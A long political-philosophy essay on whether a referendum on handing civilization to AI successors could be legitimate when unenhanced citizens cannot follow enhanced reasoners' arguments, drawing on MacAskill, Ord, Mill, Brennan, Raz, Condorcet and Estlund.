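# Democratic legitimacy when unenhanced citizens cannot follow enhanced reasoners' arguments

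## The decision, the people who take it, and the terms of the question

A political decision is legitimate when it is morally permissible to make it and enforce it on the people it binds. In democratic theories, that permission comes from the people themselves, who vote, argue in public and can remove their rulers. Voters do not follow the reasoning behind most policies, but they could follow a good deal of it if they took the time, and they can usually find someone who has done so. That might change if some members of a society came to reason far better than everyone else. Philosophers have studied parts of this problem separately, in work on topics such as rule by the knowledgeable, trust in experts and human enhancement. All of this work bears on whether humanity should give way to AI systems, a decision that a few people already debate.

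Suppose humanity has spent several thousand years, safe from war and other catastrophes, working out what future to aim for. Some people have raised their powers of reasoning far above the present human range. Others live as software. A council of such people recommends handing civilization to AI successors and publishes its full argument, with a summary that anyone can read. Unenhanced citizens, meaning adults with ordinary present-day abilities, cannot check the full argument, however clever they are or however long they try. The government calls a referendum in which every adult has a vote. Can the unenhanced citizens authorize, refuse or contest the handover, or would their participation be only a formality?

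### The long reflection

The setting of the example comes from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. MacAskill sketched the idea in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. He points out that Kant, an early champion of universal democracy, thought women had no place in civil society and ranked the races by moral worth. MacAskill thinks people today are probably making equally bad mistakes without noticing, and that a civilization that spread to the stars now would take its mistakes along. He therefore proposes a long reflection. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Then perhaps 10 billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is of value before anyone settled the stars or committed civilization to one plan. He thinks this delay is negligible compared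 with a future of billions of years.

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord describes three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, then reflects on the best use of its future, and only then acts on the answer. *What is existential security* quotes his description of existential security as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The risk has to stay low because even small annual risks add up. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, a reflection lasting 10,000 years would have only about a 37 percent chance of being completed.

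Nobody has fixed the length of the long reflection. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects estimates that run from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to "thousands or millions of years", and MacAskill once suggested a million years. Ord and MacAskill both argue for waiting because some choices cannot be undone. In an interview Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill still warned that locking in today's best guesses could entrench errors that nobody can yet see. By then he was treating the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia, a state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be.

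Arden Koehler, one of Ord's interviewers, asked him whether all this would look more like politics, with its tribalism, than like a very long philosophy seminar. Ord granted much of the point. He told Wiblin and colleagues that present political discourse falls far below what the task needs, and that he expects fights. His standard is a consensus that people in a thousand years would still accept, rather than a truce that reflects who held power when the fighting stopped. If people cannot resolve their disagreements, he would settle for the best compromise they can reach.

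Enhanced reasoners fit this picture. MacAskill's description includes "vast intelligence compared to what we have now", and he lists higher IQ among the improvements that seem good on any moral view. But he has also called it reckless to tell machines to find out what is right and then do it. He would rather have AI systems supply arguments while people keep the judgement, or have people hand it over gradually, over a very long time. That advice is sensible as long as people can judge the arguments, but in the referendum most of them cannot.

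The example also assumes that the hardest practical problem has been solved. In the example, nobody has built the successors unilaterally while others were still discussing whether to do so, and humanity can safely say no and keep thinking.

### Succession, enhancement and emulation

AI succession is the replacement of humanity by AI systems as the beings who control civilization and its future, whether or not humans survive. Some people favour it, including Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward. In *The future of AI*, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and wants people to embrace it. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks humans should not resist their "successors". Daniel Faggella, another supporter, runs a series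 of interviews on what would make a successor worthy, including *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. Others are more resigned than keen. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) writes that many people she met in San Francisco see yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes on offer, though she had lived there for only three weeks and this is an impression, not a survey. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, reports that name for the view that humanity will or should hand over control gently and by choice, and the referendum would be a way to make that choice.

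The council has two kinds of member. An enhanced reasoner is a person whose reasoning ability is well above the present human range because of a biological or technical intervention. The usual definitions are wider. *On the Need for Epistemic Enhancement* (Danaher, 2013) adopts the philosopher Allen Buchanan's account of biomedical enhancement as a deliberate intervention on the body or brain that aims to improve a capacity most people have, or to create a new one. Cognitive enhancement is biomedical enhancement aimed at the faculties for organising and processing information, such as perception, memory and reasoning. Because the definition depends on the intervention's aim, it leaves open whether the intervention works and whether it is a good thing.

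On a definition of this kind, many enhanced people would pose no problem for a democracy. Bostrom and Roache (2008), in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, imagine someone whose cognitive capacity rises from two standard deviations below the average to one below. That person has been enhanced but still reasons less well than most people. The council poses a problem because of the level its members have reached. Bostrom and Roache also ask how internal a change must be to count as enhancement. If glasses, software and personal assistants all counted, "enhancement" would mean no more than "technology". A voter who consults an AI adviser is therefore still an unenhanced citizen, though she may be much better informed.

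An emulated mind is a person's mind run as software, which people could in principle copy and run faster than a brain. People may disagree about whether such a mind belongs on the human side of the succession. Torres (2026), a critic of the whole outlook, argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that many who reject succession by AI still want posthumans, including uploaded minds, to take over from our species. On that view, an unenhanced citizen might conclude from the council's membership that a succession is already under way. The definition of AI succession does not cover emulated minds, since each began as a person. But her suspicion has some basis, because the council's software members may have less to lose from a world that suits software.

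Neither kind of reasoner exists in 2026. In 2013 Danaher listed two means of enhancement: stimulants such as modafinil, which improve concentration and alertness, and brain stimulation with magnets or electric current. No such treatment has produced a person who reasons far above the human range. Emulation of a human being remains a hope. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* reports that the head of OpenAI has signed up with a startup to have his brain digitized when he dies, because he believes this will become feasible.

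### Three ways of failing to follow an argument

"Citizens cannot follow the argument" can describe quite different situations that call for different remedies. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) is about superintelligent AI in government, not enhanced people, but its cases apply to both.

Sometimes citizens have no access to the reasoning behind a decision. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again, but its developer kept its workings a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the scores in sentencing if they were warned about the tool's limits, and it could not compel disclosure. Rost stresses that COMPAS is a simple statistical model, which anyone with some training could have understood if the company had disclosed it.

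Sometimes the reasoning is public, but citizens lack the time or training to follow it. Rost's example is a judge's 200-page opinion. Few people will read it, but a diligent reader could, and lawyers and journalists read it on behalf of everyone else.

Sometimes citizens could not follow the reasoning even with full access, unlimited time and the best teachers, because it uses mental operations that their minds cannot perform. Rost calls this incomprehensibility and distinguishes it from opacity, in which citizens lack access to the reasoning. Disclosure rules or better tools for examining what happens inside a machine may overcome opacity but will not overcome incomprehensibility, and Rost concludes that only incomprehensibility is a structural failure of legitimacy.

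His conclusion depends on the claim that the long judgment is accessible in principle because judge and citizen share a cognitive architecture. Theories of government have taken that likeness for granted, he says, because it has always held. Under Buchanan's definition, enhanced people may or may not share that architecture. Somebody with a vastly better memory and more patience has improved capacities that everybody has, while somebody with a new capacity may think in ways that no ordinary person can retrace.

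Even the improved kind of reasoner can produce arguments too long for the rest of us to follow. An argument might have a billion steps, each as easy as school algebra. A reader who checked one step a minute for eight hours a day would need about 5,700 years. She could follow any single step, so strictly speaking she lacks only time, but she is hardly better placed than someone who lacks the ability. Unlike a lack of ability, a lack of time could be overcome by dividing the steps among many people or across generations, though nobody would then hold the whole argument in mind.

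A long reflection works well against ignorance and haste because it gives people centuries to publish, teach, translate and check. If no unenhanced citizen can follow the council's argument even at the end, lack of time is an unlikely explanation, so the example is best read as a case of incomprehensibility. The council has published everything, which also rules out the trade-secret problem. But citizens who cannot follow the argument may be unable to tell whether it is too deep for them or flawed.

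### Legitimacy, authority, consent and contestation

Suppose the referendum passes by 60 to 40, but a woman who voted no runs a power station and refuses to give up the controls. The decision has legitimacy if the others may remove her and go ahead. It has authority, the power to place others under a duty to obey, if she has a duty to give up the controls once the result is in. It might be permissible to remove her even though she does nothing wrong by refusing, in which case the decision has legitimacy without authority.

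Both ideas are hard to apply when citizens cannot understand the reasons for a decision. John Rawls, as Rost summarises him, holds that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that those who use it must justify it with reasons citizens can follow. The council can offer its summary, but the summary is not what convinced the council. Joseph Raz's account of authority looks more promising. For Raz, an authority is legitimate when people who follow its directives do better at acting on the reasons they already have. They can judge it by its record without understanding how it thinks. But Raz wants them to be able to assess that record for themselves, and however often the council has been right about other matters, it has no record on this one, because humanity would be handing over civilization for the first time. Even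 if the council is right, that does not establish that it may decide, which is the point of David Estlund's distinction between an expert and a boss.

Citizens might consent to the decision or contest it. To consent is to permit something that would otherwise wrong you. A vote in favour might count as valid consent, though what makes consent valid is a large question. To contest a decision is to challenge it with a real chance of changing it. Philip Pettit treats this power as central to political freedom. On his account, people are dominated when somebody can interfere with them at will, even if that person behaves kindly.

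A society can have consent without the ability to contest decisions, and the reverse is also possible. The public doesn't vote on interest rates or otherwise consent to them, but it can contest them through legislators, who question central bankers, compare inflation with the target and can replace the people in charge. If a people voted once to give a ruler unlimited power permanently, they would have consented but would have no means of contesting the ruler's decisions.

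The words "a real chance" are easy to overlook. Under the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, national parliaments can object that a draft law belongs at a lower level of government, and if enough of them object, the European Commission must review the draft. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposed regulation on collective action by workers. The Commission was free to keep the proposal but withdrew it, saying that it did so because the proposal lacked political support among governments, not because it accepted the objection. Rost concludes that a formal check is worth little unless it is also effective. The same applies to a referendum in which voters can say no but cannot say what is wrong with the argument.

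In the council's case, people would have to contest the decision mostly before the vote, through hearings, rival reports and demands for delay. After the vote, they could contest it only if the AI successors allowed it.

### Five positions and two questions

The debates on expertise, democracy and enhancement supply five positions on what should happen in the referendum, some of which a person could combine.

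- The better reasoners should decide, because the stakes are enormous and they are the most likely to get the answer right.
- Better reasoning gives nobody a right to rule, so the council may advise but needs some other warrant to bind those who cannot follow it.
- Citizens can defer to the council on what they cannot check and still govern, provided they set the aims and keep control over whom they trust.
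- The vote becomes a formality once citizens can neither test the council's reasons nor resist its influence, whatever the ballot paper offers them.
- Society should enhance every citizen who wants it before it decides, and so close the gap instead of managing it.

The two tests for all five are whether weaker reasoners can judge stronger ones well enough to know when to trust them, and whether a people can consent to a succession that neither they nor their descendants could undo.

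## The case for letting the better reasoners decide

In the referendum, each council member has one vote, the same as a citizen who cannot follow the council's argument. Defenders of epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to those who know or reason better, think this is a bad way to make a decision that binds everyone. They can think so without looking down on ordinary people, because their best arguments start from what decision-makers owe to those who have to live with the result.

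### Extra votes for the educated

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), wanted nearly every adult to vote, but with some having more votes than others. If a matter concerns one person only, he thought, that person may follow his own opinion however foolish it is. If it concerns two people and they disagree, one of them has to give way, and Mill thought it should be the one with the worse judgement. He saw national affairs as a joint concern of this kind, so he proposed extra votes for graduates, members of the professions and people who had succeeded in mentally demanding occupations. Mill calls equal voting wrong in principle, and *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that he meant his scheme to last indefinitely, though some readers have taken it for a temporary step towards equal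 votes.

But Mill set conditions on giving educated people extra votes. The poorest person in the country must be able to sit an examination and win them. People with fewer votes must be able to understand why others have more and see that it is fair. And the educated must never have so many votes that they can outvote everyone else put together. Mill thought the best position was to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason", because he feared what people do with power that nobody can resist.

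Unenhanced citizens might well understand why the council deserves extra votes even if they cannot understand its argument, since they could have watched its members solve problems whose answers anyone can check. Mill's examination for extra votes is harder to defend, because no unenhanced citizen could pass it however long she studied. The extra votes would give the council more influence, but Mill's cap on them would still let a united unenhanced majority defeat it.

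### From bad juries to bad electorates

Jason Brennan, a contemporary political philosopher, goes further than Mill and would take the vote away from some people. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) starts from the fact that a vote is power over other people. Each voter in an electorate of a million holds only a millionth of that power, but anyone subject to it can still ask what entitles the others to their share.

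He then imagines three juries, each of which finds a defendant guilty. One jury pays no attention to the trial. Another listens but decides by wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories. The third consists of Christians who convict the defendant because he is a Muslim. Afterwards all three admit what they did. Brennan thinks that because the jurors reached their verdict in such a way, the defendant has no duty to accept it and the state would wrong him by enforcing it, even if he is guilty.

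Brennan draws from these cases what he calls the competence principle. Under this principle, it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, because of a decision made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body. It is just as unjust when a competent body makes a particular decision incompetently, so a defendant does not have to accept a verdict that jurors decided incompetently, even if they handled every other case well.

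His reason is that nobody may expose others to undue risk. Suppose a doctor asks a witch doctor what to prescribe, and the witch doctor reads the name of a drug in a bowl of alphabet soup. The doctor has wronged the patient even if the drug turns out to be the right one. It would be intolerable if the doctor could also force the patient to swallow it, as juries can force their verdicts on defendants.

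Government decisions, like verdicts, are imposed by force and can ruin lives. So the principle covers police officers, judges and ministers, and Brennan extends it to the voters who put governments in office. An electorate that chooses at random, out of wishful thinking, or because one candidate is white imposes a ruler on people who did nothing to deserve it, including children, resident foreigners and the minority who voted with care. He concludes that citizens should have to show some competence before they vote, perhaps in an exam on basic social science and the candidates. He admits that nobody knows how well real governments would run such exams, and suggests trying one in a single American state first.

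The comparison with juries fits a decision about AI succession better than it fits an ordinary election. Voters can remove a bad government at the next election, but a person whom a careless electorate had handed over to AI successors would be like a defendant with no appeal. So would people not yet born, who have no vote.

### How competent is competent enough?

Brennan claims only that incompetence disqualifies people from power. His argument does not establish who should replace them, and it does not rely on the inference Estlund rejects, that those who know more may rule because they know more. A judge can dismiss a juror who slept through the evidence without giving the verdict to a professor of criminology. The argument therefore helps the council only if unenhanced citizens are incompetent to decide about succession, which depends on how high the standard of competence is set.

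Competence might be a fixed standard. Patients have a claim to a competent surgeon rather than to the best one in the world, and a surgeon does not become incompetent when a better one moves to town. Brennan's three juries fail any standard because they ignore the evidence or are prejudiced. After several thousand years of open debate, unenhanced citizens need not fail in these ways. If competence means paying attention, reasoning honestly and treating others fairly, most of them could be competent whether or not the council existed.

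But the reason behind the principle suggests a standard that rises as better methods become available. Whether a risk is undue depends partly on what else one could have done. A surgeon who used only the methods of 1900 today would be negligent, although the good surgeons of 1900 were not. If a society ignores a far more reliable way of making decisions, the people harmed by its mistakes have a complaint. But a standard that keeps rising to the level of the best available reasoners will disqualify everyone else. It would put the experts in charge after all, and they too would be disqualified once someone built a better reasoner. The philosopher Daniel Wikler has raised a related worry about the rights of ordinary people in a society where most others are enhanced.

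Setting the standard by the task makes more sense. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Brennan added a jury whose members listen carefully but cannot process what they hear, so they end up guessing. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation*, a later paper that builds on his work, calls this the impaired jury. Unenhanced citizens in the referendum look more like these jurors than like the lazy or bigoted ones. They have done nothing wrong, but they would fall short of the standard even if no better reasoners existed.

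Two things weaken the comparison. First, a voter can sometimes decide competently without understanding the issue. Brennan describes a woman who knows nothing about the candidates except that her clever and reasonable sister supports one of them, and he grants that this may be enough. Second, a task can be too hard even for the council. Its members may reason better than anyone else and still be unable to judge a civilization run by minds stronger than their own. In that case nobody is competent to impose the handover. Brennan's principle allows for this, since it leaves open whether there should be any bosses at all. Humanity in the example can safely go on thinking, so it could simply not hand over.

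*Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* adds that voters need more competence when the vote has greater consequences. If both parties have well-justified policies and able politicians, and would have to govern under a free press and strong institutions, people's lives and liberties are about equally safe whichever party wins, so voters need little competence. If both parties turn radical and choose untested leaders, voters need much more. In the paper's analogy, almost anyone can assemble a flat-packed table, but making one from planks takes skill.

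On this view, few votes could require more competence than a vote on succession, because the two answers lead to entirely different futures and a mistaken yes is permanent. An epistocrat could say that ordinary competence is enough for ordinary elections but not for this one. That claim is more modest than Brennan's and easier to defend.

The paper nevertheless defends universal suffrage. It imagines a country with 40 million eligible voters in which only 1 percent pass a demanding test. Those 400,000 people would be able to decide well, but some might still toss a coin or sell their votes, and no test of ability can prevent that. The paper proposes lowering the demands on voters instead, by making sure that every option on the ballot is sound. That remedy is incomplete for succession, because somebody would have to certify that handing over civilization is a sound option, and if only the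 council can do that, citizens would still depend on the council's judgment. Lowering the stakes looks more promising, because handing over one limited function that people could take back would require less competence from voters than handing over everything.

### Authority without understanding

Brennan's argument can at most justify excluding the unenhanced citizens from decision-making. To show that they should obey the council, an epistocrat needs a theory of authority, and Raz's suits the case best. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their own will to someone else's, and he calls his answer the service conception.

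Under the central test, the normal justification thesis, you have authority over me if I would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to me by treating your directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member may have no opinion about slides, but she wants the club to run well, and it will run better if she follows the board's rules than if she judges each question herself. The ban then replaces the reasons for and against slides, which the board has already weighed, because a member who kept reopening the question would lose the benefit of having a board. Raz calls this replacement pre-emption.

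Citizens need not understand how a council reasoned, so a wider gap in ability only strengthens the case for obeying it. Suppose unenhanced citizens want a good future for their descendants, and the council is far better at working out what would produce one. They would do better to treat its decision as binding, which gives the council authority over them under the normal justification thesis. The council might not have authority over an enhanced dissenter who reasons as well as it does, because the test compares each person with the authority separately. Its decisions could therefore bind exactly the citizens who cannot follow its argument.

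Moving from advice to command requires a further step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates theoretical authorities, such as a doctor whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. In the referendum, the council only recommends. But anyone convinced that she would do better by obeying it has a good reason to vote as it recommends, and if enough people reason that way, its recommendation will win without the council needing extra votes.

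Raz holds, however, that an authority should act mainly on reasons that already apply to its subjects. If the council favours succession because its software members would prosper in a machine civilization, its directive fails that requirement. He also holds that passing his tests is not always enough, since other moral considerations may count against an authority.

Under another limit, the independence condition, authority does not extend to matters where it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Most people would accept the yacht club's rule about slides, but few would let a matchmaker, even an infallible one, order them to marry. With succession, an error would be so harmful that getting the answer right seems to matter most, yet whether humanity should go on governing itself is as personal a question as a whole people can face. Placani argues that people may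 be unable to rank deciding correctly against deciding for themselves, because the two values have no common measure. If so, unenhanced citizens could not say whether the independence condition holds, and the case for obeying the council would remain unsettled even if everyone agreed that the council reasons better.

That matters because Raz also requires that subjects be able to know that an authority meets his conditions. They must be able to form a reliable belief, by reasonable inquiry, that they do better by obeying. Without such a belief, he says, their belief in its authority is haphazard. Philosophers of expertise have proposed ways for laypeople to form such beliefs, for instance from an expert's past record. Placani doubts that subjects can do this. One of her reasons is that the normal justification thesis shows only that people should act as if an authority were legitimate, not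 that it is. This objection seems weak, because Raz could answer that legitimacy mostly consists in meeting his conditions. Her stronger objection here is that people often cannot tell whether following an authority has improved their conformity with reason, because what reason requires is vague. It is harder to judge whether a civilization has chosen the right heirs than whether a yacht club's marina is in order, because there is no agreed sign that the choice was right.

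Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects that Raz's service conception cannot explain the authority of democratic decisions, because that authority does not come entirely from the soundness of their outcomes. An epistocrat can accept this point and use it against democracy. If authority depends on helping people act on their reasons, universal participation alone does not give authority to a vote by people who cannot judge the question. A democrat who accepts this premise would have to show that voters collectively judge better than a council of enhanced reasoners.

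### Many ordinary minds against a few better ones

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, gave an argument for letting many people decide. His jury theorem applies to yes-or-no questions with a correct answer. Suppose each voter is more likely than not to be right, and the voters judge independently, so that one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. Then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

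If three voters are each right 55 percent of the time, all three are right in 16.6 percent of cases and exactly two are right in another 40.8 percent. The majority is therefore right about 57 percent of the time, a little more often than any one member. Larger groups gain much more, as long as their members are right more than half the time.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
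|---|---|---|
| 55% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 51% | 58% | 74% |
| 45% | 16% | Under 0.1% |

If each voter is right 55 percent of the time, a majority vote of 101 people is less reliable than a panel of enhanced reasoners whose joint verdict is right 90 percent of the time. The majority overtakes the panel at a little over 160 voters and is far more reliable at 1,001. If each voter is right only 45 percent of the time, the panel is much more reliable, and adding voters makes the majority worse.

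The mathematics also bears on Mill's extra votes. Suppose the panel's verdict goes into the same ballot as the votes of independent citizens. To make the result as accurate as possible, each judgement should count in proportion to the logarithm of the odds that it is right. A panel that is right nine times in ten should then get about as much weight as eleven citizens who are each right 55 percent of the time. That is very little among 1,001 voters, so if the citizens are independent and slightly better than chance, the epistocrat has little reason to object to equal votes.

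It is hard to establish whether unenhanced citizens are right closer to 55 or 45 percent of the time. For ordinary politics, Brennan cites research by Bryan Caplan and Scott Althaus that finds systematic errors in voters' beliefs about economics and public affairs, and he infers that voters may do worse than chance. On succession, the considerations that ordinary minds can grasp might favour the wrong answer, while the ones that correct it are too hard for them to follow. Everyone who reasoned carefully from what they could grasp would then err in the same direction.

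Some democrats reply that ignorant voters do no harm because their errors cancel out, which political scientists call the miracle of aggregation. If 951 voters toss coins and 50 know the answer, the majority is right about 95 percent of the time. But this works only if the ignorant voters are unbiased. If each of the 951 is right 45 percent of the time, the majority is right only about 7 percent of the time. Brennan dismisses the argument in a few lines because he thinks such models do not describe real democracies, and the arithmetic supports him when voters are biased.

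Independence may be even harder to secure than individual accuracy. Suppose all 1,001 voters do whatever one persuasive speaker tells them, and she is right 55 percent of the time. The majority is then also right 55 percent of the time, because the votes only repeat her judgement and add no information to it. If the voters all follow the council instead, the majority is right 90 percent of the time, as often as the council would be alone.

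An electorate can become less reliable even when only a fifth of its voters follow a council wiser than themselves. Suppose 200 of 1,001 voters follow the council and the other 801 judge for themselves, each with a 55 percent chance of being right. When the council is wrong, about 440 of the independent voters get the answer right and 361 get it wrong. The 200 followers bring the wrong votes to 561, so the wrong answer wins. The electorate is now right only about 90 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent if all 1,001 voted independently.

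If the independent voters are right only 45 percent of the time, the same 200 followers raise the electorate's accuracy from under 0.1 percent to about 90 percent. Following the council therefore makes the electorate more accurate if citizens' own judgement is worse than chance, and less accurate if it is slightly better than chance. People who cannot follow the argument have no obvious way to tell which case they are in. In the example, most of them will also have read the same summary, written by the council.

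Another defence of the crowd relies on variety. In 2004 the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a model in which a group picked at random from a large pool of problem solvers can beat a group of the best individual solvers. The best solvers tend to search in similar ways and get stuck in the same places. In a varied group, when one member gets stuck, another can usually carry on. The political theorist Hélène Landemore draws on this work in *Democratic Reason* (2012) to argue that inclusive deliberation among diverse people can outperform a group of experts.

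Rost notes that her argument assumes diversity within a shared cognitive architecture, and leaves open whether it holds against a mind of another kind. It could fail at two assumptions in Hong and Page's model. The first is that whenever one solver is stuck short of the best answer, somebody in the pool can improve on it. If no unenhanced mind can take the next step in the council's argument, adding more unenhanced minds will not supply it. The second is that all the solvers agree on which of two answers is better. If citizens cannot recognise a better answer when the council shows them one, they cannot build on it.

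Succession is more than a single problem of that sort, though, because it also involves what an unenhanced life is like and what people would lose if humanity no longer ran its own affairs. Citizens may notice things about these matters that the council misses, so a mixed body might do better than the council alone, at least where its members can still understand one another. The council may also lack variety. If half its members are copies of one emulated mind, they will tend to get stuck at the same point, and Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to count them as more than one voter.

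## The case that better reasoning gives no right to rule

Suppose the council overcomes all these doubts. Its members think independently of one another, and on questions that defeat everyone else they are nearly always right. David Estlund would still want to know what entitles them to decide. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, grants the epistocrat almost everything and resists only the last premise of her argument, which runs as follows:

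1. Political questions have correct answers.
2. Some people know those answers better than others do.
3. Those who know better what should be done have a right to rule the rest.

Many democrats reject the first premise because they think politics is a matter of preference, or the second because they think political wisdom is spread evenly. Viehoff (2016) points out in *Authority and Expertise* that people who hold either view can hardly explain why they criticize politicians or prefer one candidate to another. Estlund accepts both premises. Anyone who thinks sex discrimination is unjust believes that at least one political question has a correct answer, and nearly everyone thinks that some people judge politics much worse than others.

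Estlund rejects the third claim, that expertise gives a right to rule. He calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. In politics, expertise is a tempting substitute for consent because most citizens have never consented to their government.

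That question alone does not refute the epistocrat. She can agree that knowledge doesn't logically imply authority and still hold that, morally, wise people should rule when the stakes are high enough. Estlund also needs a reason to reject that moral claim, and his reason is that some people object because they do not believe the proposed rulers are wise.

### Whose doubts count

Suppose one religion is true, and its followers know things about how people should live that nobody else knows. If knowledge gave a right to rule, they could govern everyone by their doctrine, including people who honestly think it false. Estlund thinks that even a pope with a direct line to God could not justify coercing atheists by appeal to Catholic teaching. The atheists in this example are mistaken, but they are still owed a justification they can accept. Such cases lead Estlund to the qualified acceptability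 requirement, under which nobody may hold political power over others without a justification that every qualified point of view could accept.

The word "qualified" keeps the requirement from giving everyone a veto. Someone who believes his race should rule the others will reject any justification that treats people as equals. Estlund gives no moral weight to that objection, or to objections that depend on madness or a plain wish to dominate. Without this restriction, Nazis could block any political arrangement they dislike, though critics may call it elitist. A disqualified citizen keeps her vote and her freedom of speech, as Lister (2010) makes clear in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, but her view cannot defeat a justification that is acceptable to all qualified views.

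A view can also be qualified without being true. If only true objections counted, the council would merely have to be right.

Nobody has drawn the line exactly. When the philosopher David Enoch complained about this, Estlund (2009) conceded in *Reply to Commentators* that he had no general theory of qualification. He thinks the gap is harmless, since people can recognise that certain things are good without a complete theory of the good. That may be enough for clear cases such as Nazis and popes, but it is less satisfactory for the council, where people would disagree about the cases in between, such as a citizen who trusts the council on every subject except this one.

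Lister argues that the requirement has a deeper problem because it applies to itself. Every qualified point of view must accept it, including its standard for who is qualified. Suppose that views lie along a line, and that people regard views near their own as reasonable and distant ones as unreasonable. If the qualified set is wide, people at its two ends will reject each other's views, and if it is narrow, some members will want to admit neighbours who fall outside it. Estlund tries to avoid this by making acceptance of the correct standard a condition of being qualified. Lister objects that qualified people would then agree on the standard merely by definition.

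In a society with enhanced minds, the council might take an ordinary adult's doubts about it no more seriously than parents take a six-year-old's views on bedtime. If the council set the standard for whose objections count, no unenhanced citizen's would. But Estlund's own examples of disqualified people are the crazy and the vicious, never the slow. By that standard, a decent person of ordinary good sense stays qualified however clever her neighbours become. Estlund's argument protects unenhanced citizens only if that standard is kept.

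### Who gets enhanced first

Estlund thinks that qualified people can always doubt a claim to superior wisdom. His main example is a modern version of Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He grants that education may improve political judgement, but a group chosen for its education will also share other characteristics. Estlund notes that American college graduates were at times overwhelmingly white, male, wealthy and Christian, and that large disparities of race and class persist. Such a group may have blind spots that harm its judgement as much as education improves it. A citizen can reasonably suspect this even if she is mistaken, and so her objection defeats the case for giving graduates more power. Philosophers call this the demographic objection. Estlund's version concerns the quality of decisions. A related complaint is that unequal votes would be unfair to groups that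 already have less influence.

An epistocrat could choose graduates who match the whole population in race, sex and class. Estlund replies that the graduates may still have biases linked to some characteristic that nobody has thought to measure. He defends this by recalling the literacy tests that once kept many black Americans from voting. He thinks a literacy test would be objectionable even if it had no racial effect that anyone could detect, and that the best explanation is that citizens may object to biases they can only guess at. He admits that he can take the argument no further.

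An objection that no evidence could answer is suspiciously powerful. Yuval Eylon, another critic, turned the objection against majority rule, since a lasting majority may share a hidden bias too. Estlund answers that equal voting singles nobody out. If some people have more votes, the others can ask "why them and not me?", and someone must then show that the favoured group is wiser. Majority rule needs only the smaller claim that it does better than choosing at random, though Estlund is unsure whether all reasonable people would accept even that.

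Unenhanced citizens who cannot follow the council's arguments could still do more than guess at how its members might differ from everyone else. If enhancement were expensive, rich people would probably get it first, and if it were risky, bold people would. Emulation might require people to give up their bodies, and the volunteers would presumably be those who minded least. People who chose to become software have already decided for themselves a question much like the one they are now helping to decide for humanity.

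A lottery would remove part of the problem. Suppose the government takes ten thousand volunteers and enhances half of them, chosen by lot. At the start, 30 percent of each half favour AI succession. Twenty years later, 80 percent of the enhanced half favour it, and still only 30 percent of the rest. Chance decided who was enhanced, so wealth, boldness and earlier opinions cannot explain the difference. But the enhanced people may have seen something true that the others cannot see, or the treatment may have changed what they care about. The figures would not show which. A reasonable citizen could therefore still suspect a hidden bias, even though the lottery had removed any bias in selection.

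### When it is wrong to refuse

Estlund also has a theory, which he calls normative consent, of how people can come under authority without agreeing to it, and the council might try to use it. Consent sometimes doesn't count. If a man threatens to kill you unless you lend him your car, your "yes" doesn't give him permission to take it. Estlund thinks a refusal can also fail to count when it is wrong to refuse. Suppose a friend who has helped you a great deal lately needs you to spend an afternoon clearing out her garage under her direction, and it would be wrong to say no. Estlund thinks that even if you refuse, her instructions bind you as if you had agreed.

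Normative consent creates duties but does not permit force. If you wrongly refuse to lend your car, your friend still may not take it, and if you refuse to help with the garage, she may not drag you there. So even if unenhanced citizens were wrong to refuse the council's rule, the council would gain authority but not legitimacy. The woman who runs the power station would have a duty to give up the controls, but the council would need further justification to remove her.

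Estlund's main example of a wrongful refusal concerns criminal justice. A world without public courts would be a humanitarian disaster on the scale of world poverty, and everyone has some duty to help prevent it. Part of that duty is committing to obey the local courts. Since it would be wrong to refuse, the courts have authority even over people who were never asked to commit. Estlund extends this argument to democracy. Just laws matter enormously, democratic procedures produce them more often than chance would, and no undemocratic procedure would be acceptable as better from every qualified point of view. People would therefore be wrong to refuse democracy's authority.

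The council would need a task as pressing as public justice, and the example doesn't supply one, because humanity has already made itself safe and can go on thinking. If the AI civilization would be much better than the present one, each century of delay loses something, but MacAskill reckons the loss is very small. Refusing the council's rule in these conditions seems to wrong no one, much like declining an offer.

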